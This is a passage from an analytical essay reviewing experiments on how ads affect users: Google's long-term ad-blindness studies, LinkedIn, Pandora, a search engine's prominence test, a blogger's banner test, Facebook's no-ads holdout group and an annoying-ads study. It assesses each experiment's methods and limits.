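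A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, which may take months. The design in the right-hand column avoids the wait. Each day, the engine draws a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise see A, shows them B for that day only, and compares them with the people who have been seeing B all along. The daily comparisons track how users' habits change during the treatment. The pool has to be large because users who were sampled often would start learning too. Hohnhold and colleagues call this the cookie-cookie-day comparison because Google recognises a returning browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the device.

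### What Google found

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ad system that altered the ad load or the ranking. In some groups people became more willing to click and in others less, depending on the average quality of the ads they saw. Each group moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fitted these paths reasonably well:

learned effect after t months = final effect × (1 − e^(−k × t))

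The learning rate is k, and the same value worked for all ten groups. If the final effect is −10% and half of the remaining change appears each month, the effect is −5% after one month, −7.5% after two and −8.75% after three. A publisher that knew k could therefore estimate the final effect before a study ended.

The curve shows the average of a whole group, so it doesn't establish that each person gradually loses interest. The average would fall in the same way if a few people each week suddenly and permanently lost interest in ads. Some effects also don't settle within a study's usual three months. Sigerson and colleagues quote Google's finding that in experiments with mobile ad load, the learned effects were still increasing "even after many weeks of treatment".

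The quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked determined the direction, with better ads leading to sightedness and worse ones to blindness. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, the conference paper on this work, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good its landing page (the page the ad leads to) was.

This also explains how ad load can matter, because a publisher that adds positions has to fill them with ads that didn't qualify before, which lowers average quality. Greg Linden, who co-wrote the simulation of the pollution effect, describes this process in a blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), and concludes that most websites show too many ads to maximise their long-run profits. That is possible, but one search engine is little evidence for a claim about most websites. Hohnhold and O'Brien make the weaker claim that attention to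 user satisfaction could help to reduce ad load across the internet without hurting business.

The experiments establish the direction of the effect that Linden and his colleagues assumed in their simulation, but not its size at each exponent. The recommendations drawn from the simulation depended on that size.

### Turning the measurement into a metric

Google runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and can't spend three months on each. Its search ads group therefore built a model that predicts the learned effect from measures of ad quality available early in a test. It added the prediction to the criterion by which it judged changes to the ad system. In a simplified form:

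1 + long-run change in revenue ≈ (1 + short-run change in revenue) × (1 + predicted learned change in click rate)

In the example, 130 ads with a click rate of 4.0% bring 5.2 clicks, against 5.0 clicks from the original 100 ads. At the same price per click, B raises revenue by 4% in the short run. If the model predicts that users will become 10% less willing to click, predicted long-run revenue is 1.04 × 0.90 ≈ 0.94 of the original, a loss of about 6%. A team that looked only at short-run revenue would launch B despite this loss. The learned effect is smaller than the immediate fall in the click rate (10% against 20%), but it outweighs the short-run gain of only 4%.

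The model is fitted to very few studies, since each one takes about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues describe having "extremely small data at Google". With so few studies and many possible explanations for their results, a complicated model can fit past results perfectly but fail to predict new ones. The usual safeguard is to leave out some studies, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the ones left out. But if one of the remaining studies tested nearly the same change as one left out, the model will look more accurate than it is. Google's team learned to leave out similar studies together and to prefer simple models that people could understand.

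### The 2011 auction and the cut in mobile ads

In 2011 Google changed the ranking function of its search ad auction to account for the long-run effect of showing each ad, and gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the long-term studies were crucial to both motivating and evaluating the change.

The ordinary rank-score counts a click in an ad's favor even when the user is disappointed afterward. The deceptive ad E, which tricked one viewer in five into clicking, therefore gained from every disappointed visitor. A score that includes satisfaction after the click can lower E on the page without lowering honest ads that people click just as often. This adjustment is close to the charge per click in the theory of user costs, and experiments now support it. The accounts of the change don't give the size of the new weight, so outsiders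 can't check whether an ad's ranking penalty matches the later clicks Google loses because of that ad.

The other application was on phones, where the learned effects were strong. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%. It rolled out one of these cuts over ten weeks, adding a tenth of its traffic each week, and kept a holdout group on the old ad load. This staggered launch worked like the daily comparison. On any given day, all the groups that had received the change had the same reduced ad load, but some had had it for weeks longer. Each group's click rate jumped because the remaining ads were better, then kept climbing as users learned that ads were worth looking at.

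Google reported gains for both users and the business, but the business gain was partly a forecast. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017), the Google researchers write that they "estimated" that users would respond well enough for long-run revenue to rise.

Gwern, a blogger who ran an ad experiment on his own site, doubts that clicks alone could explain the result. He argues that if a publisher shows half as many ads, each has to earn twice as much to make up for it, but the click rate in Google's chart rose by at most about 20%. He infers that people must have made 50 to 70% more searches. This seems to be a mistake, because the chart covers one step of the reduction, while the 50% is the total of all the steps. He also assumes the removed ads earned as much as the ones that stayed. In the earlier example, going back from 130 ads to 100 removes 23% of the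 ads but only 4% of the clicks. But he is right that Google didn't publish enough for anyone else to work out where the extra revenue would come from.

### LinkedIn changes the spacing

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applied Google's method to the feed of LinkedIn, a professional social network. LinkedIn places ads between the posts in its feed and sets a minimum gap between ads, normally 6. For around three months, fixed groups of about a million mobile app members each were assigned minimum gaps ranging from 3 to 9.

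For the daily comparison, LinkedIn used a pool of about 50 million members who nearly always saw the normal gap. They saw a test gap only 0.42% of the time, or about once in 240. The learned effect on the click rate was then:

learned effect = (click rate in the fixed group − click rate in the pool at the same gap) ÷ click rate in the pool at the same gap

Compared with people who saw the same gap only occasionally, the group with a gap of 3 had become less willing to click ads, and the group with a gap of 9 had become more willing. This learned effect added to the immediate drop in click rate from showing more ads, but was much smaller. Learning gradually reduced the extra revenue from closely spaced ads, but after three months they still brought in more than ads with the normal spacing.

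Less active members changed more over time. At first, click rates changed two to three times as much for people who visited every day as for people who hadn't visited for a month. The change for daily visitors then stayed flat, while occasional visitors slowly caught up. Yan and colleagues conclude that active members learn fast. Their figures for daily and occasional visitors come from an ordinary A/B comparison between the fixed groups and members on the normal spacing, so a daily visitor who learned to skip ads within a week would appear to have reacted strongly at once and learned nothing afterwards.

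The totals for the feed similarly hid the behavior of occasional visitors. With more ads, members liked, shared or otherwise interacted with posts less often, but this loss did not grow over the three months. The number of different people who interacted at all kept changing. Active members account for most of the interactions, so the total is a poor measure of whether the others are gradually leaving.

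Most of the learned effects had not levelled off when Yan and colleagues reported them. Ad clicks are so rare that the researchers averaged the figures over 28 days, so three months gave them only about three separate readings. The effects might have grown much larger or might have been close to levelling off. Gwern extrapolates from the trend that LinkedIn's normal ad load reduces members' activity by more than 12% compared with no ads, but the experiment had no group without ads and does not support so precise a figure.

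### Why the two companies got different results

The results conflict less than they seem to. Hohnhold and colleagues also say that learned effects are often much subtler than immediate ones. Google acted on them because they were large enough to change decisions, especially on phones. At LinkedIn, placing ads closer together raised short-term revenue so much that a modest loss of attention could not cancel the gain.

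Several of Google's tests also changed the ranking as well as the ad load, so people in different groups saw better or worse ads. LinkedIn changed the spacing and relied on its relevance models to keep ad quality the same. If people learn to look at ads or skip them based on quality, LinkedIn's experiment should have had only a small effect, and it did. This supports Google's explanation, but only if quality stayed the same. It may not have, because a member who sees ads twice as often will eventually get less suitable ones, especially if few advertisers want to reach them.

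Habits may also form differently in a feed. Search ads usually appear together in a familiar place, so a practised user can skip them all at once. In a feed, people have to notice each ad before they can skip it. They also have no query to compare the ad with, so its relevance depends on how well the publisher has matched it to the person. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, argue that precise targeting improves this match and is one reason so many platforms are funded by advertising.

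Finally, three months gives infrequent users little chance to learn. Someone who opens LinkedIn once a month would see the new spacing on about three visits, while someone who searches ten times a day would make hundreds of searches. Sigerson and colleagues report that in Pandora's multi-year experiment with audio ads, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

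No public study from these two years appears to have repeated Google's daily comparison for ads. The closest is Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's app store experiment, in which daily use drifted downwards among people who saw at least four ads per search.

That experiment had no group that was new to the heavier ad load, so it can't separate learning from other changes in the ads. On searches where ads rarely led to an install, three or four ads earned less than one ad did. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the added ads drew attention away from the top ad. But these users had been seeing extra ads for weeks, and some of them may have stopped looking at ads. A small sample of users who got extra ads for one day at a time would have shown which explanation was right.

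Most of the experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This evidence suggests that most companies can usually trust the direction of a short test's result.

Ad teams have less reason to trust it, because adding weak ads to a page resembles two of the experts' exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, and games that take so much money from players that they leave. The evidence from long tests is also skewed, since companies tend to stop a test early if its effect is very large.

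The shortage of data that Google's paper described is still common eleven years later. According to Sigerson and colleagues, many organisations have run too few long experiments to learn which early signs predict long-run results. They also warn that a sign can stop predicting those results once a team pursues it directly. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then tries to raise 7-day engagement by sending notifications every 7 days. Google's metric could fail in the same way if advertisers found changes that raised their quality scores without making their ads more useful.

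### Expiring cookies, new layouts and advertisers' reactions

If someone deletes their cookies or their browser discards them, they look like a new user when they return and may be assigned to a different group. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that this can distort long tests, and that the people who remain at the end may not be typical of those who started.

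Hohnhold and colleagues had often heard the objection that the effects they measured might come from which cookies last, rather than from users learning. They reply that ad quality predicts the effects, and that there is no obvious reason why ad quality would predict an error caused by cookies. They also checked that stronger treatments had stronger effects and that no differences appeared where none should exist.

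This is a good reply to the objection that the effect isn't real, but the estimated size could still be wrong. If a third of the people in the group accustomed to B had just arrived from A, a true effect of −10% would look like −6.7%. Bad ads might also drive the most irritated users to leave or install an ad blocker. The experiment would then understate the harm because the remaining users would be more tolerant, and ad quality would predict that distortion very well. LinkedIn avoided the problem of expiring cookies because its members log in, but it could not record ad clicks from people who had stopped visiting.

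A bigger gap in the metric is that it omits changes in layout, which Hohnhold and colleagues left out of the model because users' reactions to them were much harder to predict. Yet changing the layout is the easiest way for a publisher to gain clicks at users' expense. If Google made its ad labels fainter, more people would click ads by mistake, even though the ads and their landing pages stayed the same. A model based only on quality would predict no ad blindness, so the change would seem to be pure gain. Google would need a new three-month study to find out whether users eventually became warier.

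The experiments also don't measure how advertisers react. Google assigned users to groups, but every advertiser could reach people in all of them, so the effects on advertisers were mixed together. Advertisers would hardly notice if Google showed fewer ads to 1% of users, but if it did so for everyone, they would have to compete for fewer places and might bid more, which would raise their costs and Google's revenue. Some might instead spend their money elsewhere. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are unsuited to measuring these responses.

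### Future clicks and users' welfare

The experiments measure something close to users' readiness to click in Cai and colleagues' model. This readiness is valuable to a publisher because clicks bring in money, but users who click more may be no better off.

Users can learn to click fewer ads without being worse off. Some eBay customers searched for "eBay shoes" and clicked the ad when a free link would have taken them to the same site. If they learn to use the free link, Google will record ads blindness and lose revenue, but the customers will lose nothing and eBay will save the price of the click. Someone who discovers that the ordinary results are usually better than the ads has also learned something useful. Ad clicks can also rise because search results get worse, as they did when a software bug at Bing produced terrible results that made the ads look good by comparison.

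Google found that people became more willing to click ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages. Such ads probably do help people, so the metric partly reflects user satisfaction, and changes of this kind benefit both Google and its users. But the metric rewards better ads only to the extent that they bring more clicks later. It gives Google no reason to remove an ad that wastes people's time without making them less willing to click ads later, or to show fewer ads because people would find what they want faster.

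A drop in the number of visits would be stronger evidence of harm. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Google's researchers report no statistically significant effect of learning on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. They suspect this was because Google already paid attention to ad quality, and they add that experiments on other sites suggest learning can affect how much people use a site.

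## Experiments on whether ads drive users away

A publisher can still show ads to users who have learned to skip them, but it earns nothing from users who have left. Two large experiments measured whether ads make people use a service less, with opposite results. People listened less to an internet radio service when it played more ads, but they searched less on a search engine when it made its ads less prominent.

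### Twenty-one months of ads at Pandora

The radio service Pandora streams free music interrupted by audio ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, it gave fixed groups of listeners different numbers of ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*.

Pandora normally stopped the music four times an hour, alternating between one ad and two, for an average of 1.5 per break. The experiment combined three, four or six breaks an hour with 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% formed a control group that kept the normal schedule. Everyone stayed in the same group for all 21 months, and new listeners joined the groups at random.

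The schedules ranged from three to twelve ads an hour, but the group averages ran only from 2.7 to 5.0, with 3.6 in the control group. Pandora often had no suitable ad to play, because advertisers had paid to reach particular audiences (men aged 25 to 44 in San Diego, for example) and limited how often one person could hear the same ad. The experiment also changed the ad schedule only in the mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. Goli and colleagues therefore compared the groups' average ad loads, which differed because of the random assignment, and ignored differences between people within a group.

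In the final month, people on the heaviest ad schedule listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and people on the lightest listened for 1.8% more. The other groups fell close to a straight line between them. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% and the number of days people listened by 1.9%. How Pandora arranged the ads hardly mattered. Two breaks with one ad each seemed slightly less off-putting than one break with two, but the difference was statistically significant only for days listened, not for hours.

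On the days they used Pandora, people listened for almost as long as before. Shorter listening on those days accounted for only 18% of the lost hours. Another 42% came from people who listened on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues suggest that external factors, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long a session lasts. A system that plans over a single visit, like the one Meta built to adjust its ad load, would miss most of a loss like this.

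The loss also grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off. At the start, 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2%, but by the end the same increase reduced it by 0.7%. A test of a month or two would therefore have found about a third of the effect. The app store experiment described earlier stopped after 66 days, and at that point in Pandora's experiment most of the loss had yet to appear.

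### Why more ads could still pay

The loss in listening was small compared with the increase in ads. People on the heaviest ad schedule heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so Pandora played them about 34% more ads in total. If every ad had earned the same amount, revenue from these listeners would have risen by about a third. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, since a publisher with more ad time to sell may have to lower its prices. Goli and colleagues could not calculate the actual gain because their agreement with Pandora ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis.

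An extra ad reduced listening on Pandora only slightly, but the listening figures don't measure how much it annoyed people who kept listening.

The extra ads also led some listeners to subscribe to Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. For every 1,000 listeners, one more ad per hour led to about 1.5 more subscribers by the end of the experiment, worth about $7 a month in total, while about 3.4 more people stopped listening. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, and younger listeners were more likely to leave.

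These subscribers complicate the idea of a user cost, because someone who hates the ads enough to pay for their removal may bring in more money as a result of the harm. A charge based on lost revenue would then be negative, and the publisher would have a reason to make the free service worse for the people most likely to pay. Goli and colleagues describe a similar result from a follow-up study based on a later Pandora experiment. It found that Pandora could raise subscription profits without lowering ad profits by playing more ads to some listeners and fewer to others, though possibly at the expense of listeners' welfare.

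### What ordinary listening data would have suggested

Pandora could have skipped the experiment and compared people who happened to hear different numbers of ads. Goli and colleagues tried this with the 18 million people in the control group, using several standard methods. These are the estimated effects of one more ad per hour:

| Method | Change in hours listened |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
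| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different ages and cities | −11.5% |
| Changes in the same listener over 20 months | −6.6% |

The last method used only people who were listening before the experiment. The experiment gave −2.3% for them, so the method's estimate was also almost three times too large.

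One likely cause is the limit on repeating an ad. Suppose that two listeners don't care about ads. One listens for an hour a day and hears four ads. The other listens for eight hours, but Pandora runs out of ads it may play after four hours and 16 ads, so this listener averages two an hour. The second listener's ad load is lower because of the longer listening, but someone comparing the two would conclude that halving the ads makes people listen eight times as long.

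The statistical adjustments made the estimate worse, and a researcher without the experiment could not have known this. For subscriptions, the estimate from non-experimental data even had the wrong sign, suggesting that more ads led to fewer subscribers.

This is a reason to be careful with studies of ad blockers. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* describes a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which people who installed a blocker went on to spend 28% more time browsing than similar people who did not. Having no ads may explain some of that difference. But people may also install a blocker just when they start to use the web more, and matching them with similar users cannot rule that out.

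### A search engine with less prominent ads

In 2017, a widely used US search engine ran a two-month experiment on about 3.3 million users. For half of them, it raised the score an ad needed to appear above or among the ordinary results. Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed the results in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*. Kinni (2024) reports in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* that the change moved 17% of the ads in the main column to the side of the page. The total number of ads per page hardly changed, so the experiment tested the prominence of ads more than their number.

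People shown less prominent ads clicked on about 4% fewer ads, and the search engine's revenue fell by an estimated 4.3% to 14.6%. The range is wide because Sahni and Zhang did not have actual revenue data, so they valued the clicks using price estimates from a Google tool for advertisers.

Revenue fell, as expected, but people shown less advertising also made about 2.4% fewer searches than those with the usual ads. If ads were only a nuisance that people accepted in exchange for a free service, reducing them should have led people to use the service more.

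### More searches can mean worse results

Another possible explanation is that prominent ads got in people's way, so those who saw the usual pages had to search more to find the same things. During the Bing bug described earlier, very poor results similarly raised both queries and ad revenue per user.

Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem to the way Bing counted its success, which they split into three factors:

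queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment can't measure the first factor, because its designers decide how many people go into each group. The third is ambiguous, because fewer queries per session can mean either that people found what they wanted quickly or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back.

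Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a month and needs two queries per visit, for a total of 20. Worse results raise this to three queries per visit, and the person visits only eight times. Total queries rise by 20% to 24, so a team that measured only queries would see an improvement even though visits fell by 20%.

Bing therefore weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of their book on online experiments.

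Visit counts can also be misleading, because a person who gives up and tries again an hour later generates two sessions. A good ad may even reduce use. Sahni and Zhang give the example of a Pandora listener who hears an ad for a freelance work site, finds a job through it and has less time to listen.

Sahni and Zhang checked in several ways whether people searched more because the ads frustrated them. People who saw the usual ads had more sessions as well as more searches. The difference also lasted after the test, when both groups saw the same pages again. If the ads had only slowed people down, it should have disappeared. On searches where the more prominent ads drew extra clicks, people searched more on later days but not on the same day, which suggests that they came back because the first visit had gone well.

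The most telling check was on people who had earlier used the search engine to look for a competitor. They knew of an alternative and could easily have left, so if prominent ads annoyed them, they should have searched less. Instead, they made about 2.5% more searches with the usual ads than without them, while other people's searches hardly differed. The estimate is rough because only 1.5% of users were in this group.

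### What the ads added

Sahni and Zhang think the ads showed people websites that the ordinary results had missed. A search engine ranks a site partly by how many other sites link to it, because the site's owner can't easily fake those links. A good new site has few links, so it ranks low for a while. Its owner knows what it offers and can buy an ad, which will pay for itself only if enough visitors find the site useful. The owner's willingness to pay therefore gives the search engine some information that its ranking lacks.

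Several results from the experiment support this. When the ads became less prominent, the newest tenth of websites lost 10% of their traffic. Over 30% of the sites that advertised never appeared in the ordinary results during the test. Prominent ads increased searching most in states where the largest share of local businesses had a website. The increase was also largest on searches where the ordinary results had drawn few clicks in the past or kept repeating the same site.

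This is better evidence of a benefit to new advertisers than a rise in total ad spending would be, because it shows who loses when the ads move aside. But it measures visits, not profit, and the sites had to pay for the clicks on their ads.

The average effect on searches is less certain, because a few people search so much that they dominate the average. Without the top 0.05% of users, the gap between the groups shrinks from 2.5% to 0.55%. The typical person's behaviour did not change, and the increase appeared only among the roughly 5% who searched most.

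The study leaves out the search engine's frequent users because a fault in the code that assigned people to groups meant they were not properly randomised. Half of the people with the usual ads made no more than two searches in two months. Kinni reports that use dropped most among the least frequent users, which suggests that regular users might have reacted less. They have had more time to find the websites they need and to learn to skip ads.

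The test also provides little evidence about ads other than those near the threshold, which had scored well enough to appear in the main column under the usual rules. Sahni told Kinni that it is "certainly not the case" that all search ads are good.

### A banner on one blog

Small sites rarely run such experiments because they have too few visitors. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* reports an attempt by Gwern, whose site earned about $360 a year from a Google banner above each article. Gwern decided in advance that this income was worth losing up to about 3% of traffic.

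Gwern switched the banner on or off at random for the whole site, two days at a time, for 288 days in 2017. A reader who dislikes the ads may also be less likely to share the article, which reduces visits by people who have never seen the site. Gwern chose this design because an ordinary A/B test, which assigns people to groups, would miss that loss.

The site averaged 1,309 page views on days with the banner and 1,328 on days without it, a difference of 1.4%, which is well within the range of chance. But the switch used the date on each visitor's device, so people in other time zones saw ads on days that should have had none. Gwern therefore replaced the random schedule with the measured share of page views with ads, in a model that also accounted for changes in traffic over time. The estimated loss of traffic if every reader saw the banner was 14%, with a range of 13% to 16%.

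That range greatly understates the uncertainty. Gwern's model assumed that ads could only reduce traffic, so it still estimated an average loss of 3.5% when Gwern randomly shuffled the ad data among the days. Only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a loss as large as the estimate from the actual data, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a change in who was visiting could also explain the result, because about 60% of Gwern's readers used ad blockers and the share of page views with ads depends partly on the mix of visitors. If a link on a technical forum brought in many ad-blocker users, traffic would rise while the share of views with ads fell, and the banner would appear to reduce traffic. Pandora's heavy listeners created the same kind of misleading correlation.

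Gwern also reports that the site as a whole lost 9.7% of its traffic, since not everyone saw the banner. This figure is an average of daily percentages. In total, the model predicts 15,458 missing page views against 380,140 actual ones, or about 4%.

A second test in 2018 and 2019 fixed the time-zone problem and used a small static image that would not slow the page down. Surges of visitors spoiled the first six months of data, and some estimates ranged from a 14% loss to an 18% gain. Gwern extended the test to December 2019 but has not published a final analysis. The two tests neither establish nor rule out a loss big enough to matter to a small site.

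### Why the answers differ

| Service | Change in the ads | Length | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | 38% more audio ads per hour | 21 months | 2.9% fewer hours |
| Search engine | 17% of main-column ads moved aside | 2 months | 0.5% to 2.4% fewer searches |
| Android app store | Six ads per search instead of one | 66 days | Up to 2.2% less daily engagement |
| Flipkart | Ads raised from 16% to 26% of results | 8 days | No overall change in clicks or purchases |
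| gwern.net | Banner switched on and off | 288 days | No clear difference |

The kind of ad explains part of the difference. An audio ad takes up the listener's time even when it isn't useful, but people can quickly skip a text ad on a search page. A search ad can also be what the person was looking for, while a Pandora ad might interest listeners but can't provide the music they came for.

Relevant ads can still reduce total purchases, though. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* found this on a shopping site, where ads match the search as well as they do on a search engine. This may be because a marketplace already lists all of its sellers and has data on how well their products sell, so an ad is less likely to reveal a good product that the ordinary ranking has missed.

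The effect of showing fewer ads also depends on how many there were at the start. The search engine's usual pages averaged one ad in the main column, and 61% had none. Raising the reserve helps users only up to a point, and this search engine had apparently reached or passed that point for the people in the test. Google's phone pages presumably had not reached it, since Google cut their ads by half and reported that users benefited. At Pandora, people listened more with every reduction in ads, down to the lightest schedule tested.

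Columbia Business School reports that Flipkart's shoppers had a high tolerance for ads, and one of the researchers concluded that marketplaces can earn more from ads without affecting shoppers' experience. The eight-day test was long enough to show whether people buy less on the spot, but Pandora's results suggest that it was far too short to show whether they come back less often. The search engine's result is harder to attribute to a short test, because a longer one would have had to reverse the effect, not just enlarge it.

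Finally, people can leave only if they have an alternative. Pandora's listeners could switch to another service or pay for the ad-free version, yet they took a year to react fully. The lack of a significant effect on the number of Google's users could mean that its ads did little harm, or that people who disliked them saw no good alternative. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how much the ads bother the people who stay, which they can measure by offering those people money.

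## Experiments that put a price on ads for users

Economists can put a price on ads by paying people to give up a service for a while. If ads make the service worse, people who see them should accept less money to give it up than people who don't.

### Why researchers offer money

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, point out that the usual measures are ambiguous. If people buy more after seeing ads, the ads may have saved them a search or led them to buy something they didn't need. Similarly, people who spend less time on a site because of its ads may be annoyed, or they may have followed an ad to a shop they like.

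People lose nothing by carelessly answering an ordinary survey question about what a service is worth. In an incentivised choice, researchers offer each person a random amount of money to stop using the service for a month, and carry out some of the offers that people accept. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $30 to someone. Refusing $40 would give up a chance to gain $10, while accepting $20 would risk a loss of $10. The person therefore does best by answering honestly, and can't raise the offer by answering differently because the amount is random.

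Each person reacts to only one amount, so the researchers estimate a group's median valuation from the pattern of refusals:

log-odds of refusing = a − b × ln(offer)

The odds of refusing are the number of people who refuse divided by the number who accept. At the median these numbers are equal, so the odds are 1, their logarithm is 0, and the median valuation is e^(a ÷ b). Brynjolfsson and colleagues let a and b differ between people with and without ads, which gives two medians to compare.

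### Facebook's no-ads group

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users as a holdout group, with no ads in their news feed. These users don't know they are in the group, and they may still see a few ads elsewhere, such as banners on the desktop site. In March and April 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed people from this group and ordinary users in 13 countries, offering each person between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month. Their working paper (2024) reports 53,166 answers, including 13,449 from the holdout group.

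| Users | Median without ads | Median with ads | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.90 | −$3.06 to $1.25 |
| United States | $52.90 | $48.53 | −$4.38 | −$12.82 to $4.07 |
| Newest third of accounts | $23.92 | $21.64 | −$2.29 | −$5.25 to $0.68 |
| Oldest third of accounts | $44.65 | $46.29 | $1.64 | −$4.04 to $7.31 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the study in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2025, with the same medians and a sample of 53,083, after dropping 83 people because of data-logging problems. The working paper's abstract reports no significant difference in "welfare gains from using Facebook", while the published abstract refers to users' valuation of Facebook, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

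People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may send people to other sites or replace more absorbing posts. They consider the valuations a better guide to welfare than time spent, because real money was at stake in the valuations.

But the two results may not conflict. If Facebook's value to users had fallen by 9.4%, as the time they spent on it did, the median valuation would have dropped by $3.00, which is just inside the 95% interval. The valuations are therefore compatible with ads doing no harm and with ads reducing Facebook's value as much as they reduce its use.

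The smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of the median valuation. By coincidence, $3.18 is also what Facebook earned per user per month worldwide in early 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare that revenue with the whole value of Facebook to its users, which is about ten times as large. But whether the ads are worth showing depends on how the revenue compares with the harm the ads do, which the study estimates imprecisely. In Europe, Facebook earned $5.12 per user per month. The interval for the ads' effect on the median valuation in the study's seven European Economic Area countries runs from a loss of $4.06, almost four fifths of that revenue, to a gain of $2.60.

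### People the comparison may miss

The survey reached only people who still used Facebook. As in Google's long-term experiments, the result would understate the harm if ads had already driven away the people who hated them most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that people with ads had on average been on Facebook slightly longer, the opposite of what one would expect if the objection were correct. The median account in both groups was more than 11 years old, and the medians differed by only 11 days. Adjusting for account age did not change the result. They also imagined adding enough long-standing users to the no-ads group to make the medians equal. The difference between the groups remained insignificant whether these extra users valued Facebook very highly or hardly at all.

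This makes it unlikely that many long-standing users left. But if ads drove away one in twenty of each year's newcomers, the remaining accounts would be just as old as before. The imaginary users are also in the wrong group, since the worry is that people are missing from the group with ads. The paper doesn't report the share of each group still active in 2022, which would allow a direct check.

People with ads were also less likely to complete the survey (2.4% of those who saw the invitation, against 3.1% of those without ads). The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's Facebook users by characteristics such as age, gender and activity, and the result was much the same without the weights. Weighting can't correct for a dislike of ads that these characteristics don't reveal.

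A median can also stay the same when ads make most users worse off. If five users value a service at $5, $10, $30, $80 and $100, and ads take $4 off every valuation except the third, four of them are worse off but the median is still $30. In a presentation of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 19% of people valued a month of Facebook at less than $5 and 24% at more than $100. No offer went outside that range, so someone whose valuation fell from $300 to $150 because of ads would refuse every offer both before and after.

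The dollar amounts are not very reliable. The researchers had planned to also use a second offer to each person, but dropped it because people seemed to anchor on the first amount. Including the second offer made the medians substantially higher. When the researchers emailed real offers to 381 people, only 170 accepted and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month. Some emails probably went unread, and some people may have found that they valued Facebook more than they had thought. These problems matter less for the comparison between the two groups, as long as they affect both equally. The analysis with both offers also found no difference between the groups.

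The paper discloses that all seven researchers had ties to Meta, which owns Facebook. Four worked at Meta and had a financial interest in the company, a fifth was an employee during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. Nobody outside Meta could have run the experiment, because it depended on the holdout group and on Facebook's records of who had deactivated their account.

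Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, an independent team, later ran a similar experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users. They used a browser extension to hide 82% of the ads that one group would otherwise have seen. Hiding the ads also had no significant effect on how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks. But with only about 400 people in each group, the estimate is much less precise than Meta's.

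### Paying people to work beside annoying ads

An effect may be hard to find because studies mix good and bad ads together. *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2013) separated them by asking people to rate how annoying they found 72 animated ads and still versions made from each ad's last frame. The 21 most annoying ads were all animated, and the 24 least annoying were all still. People complained mostly about movement and distraction, but also about ads that looked like scams or made no sense, such as a dancing wizard advertising online classes.

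The researchers then hired 1,223 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to sort emails into categories for as long as they liked. They randomly assigned each worker a rate of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email. Each worker saw either two of the ten most annoying ads beside each email, two of the ten least annoying, or no ads.

Workers got through about 19% more emails with the good ads than with the annoying ones, and 25% more with no ads. To turn this into money, Goldstein and colleagues compared it with the effect of higher pay. A raise of 0.2 cents per email led people to view 16.58 more emails on average, and removing the annoying ads led them to view 12.68 more. So:

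cost of the annoying ads = 0.2 cents × 12.68 ÷ 16.58 ≈ 0.153 cents per page

Removing annoying ads entirely was worth $1.53 per thousand pages. Replacing them with good ads was worth $1.15, and removing the good ads added only 38 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Annoying ads also lowered workers' accuracy in sorting emails by two to three percentage points compared with good ads or no ads. Overall accuracy was about 91%.

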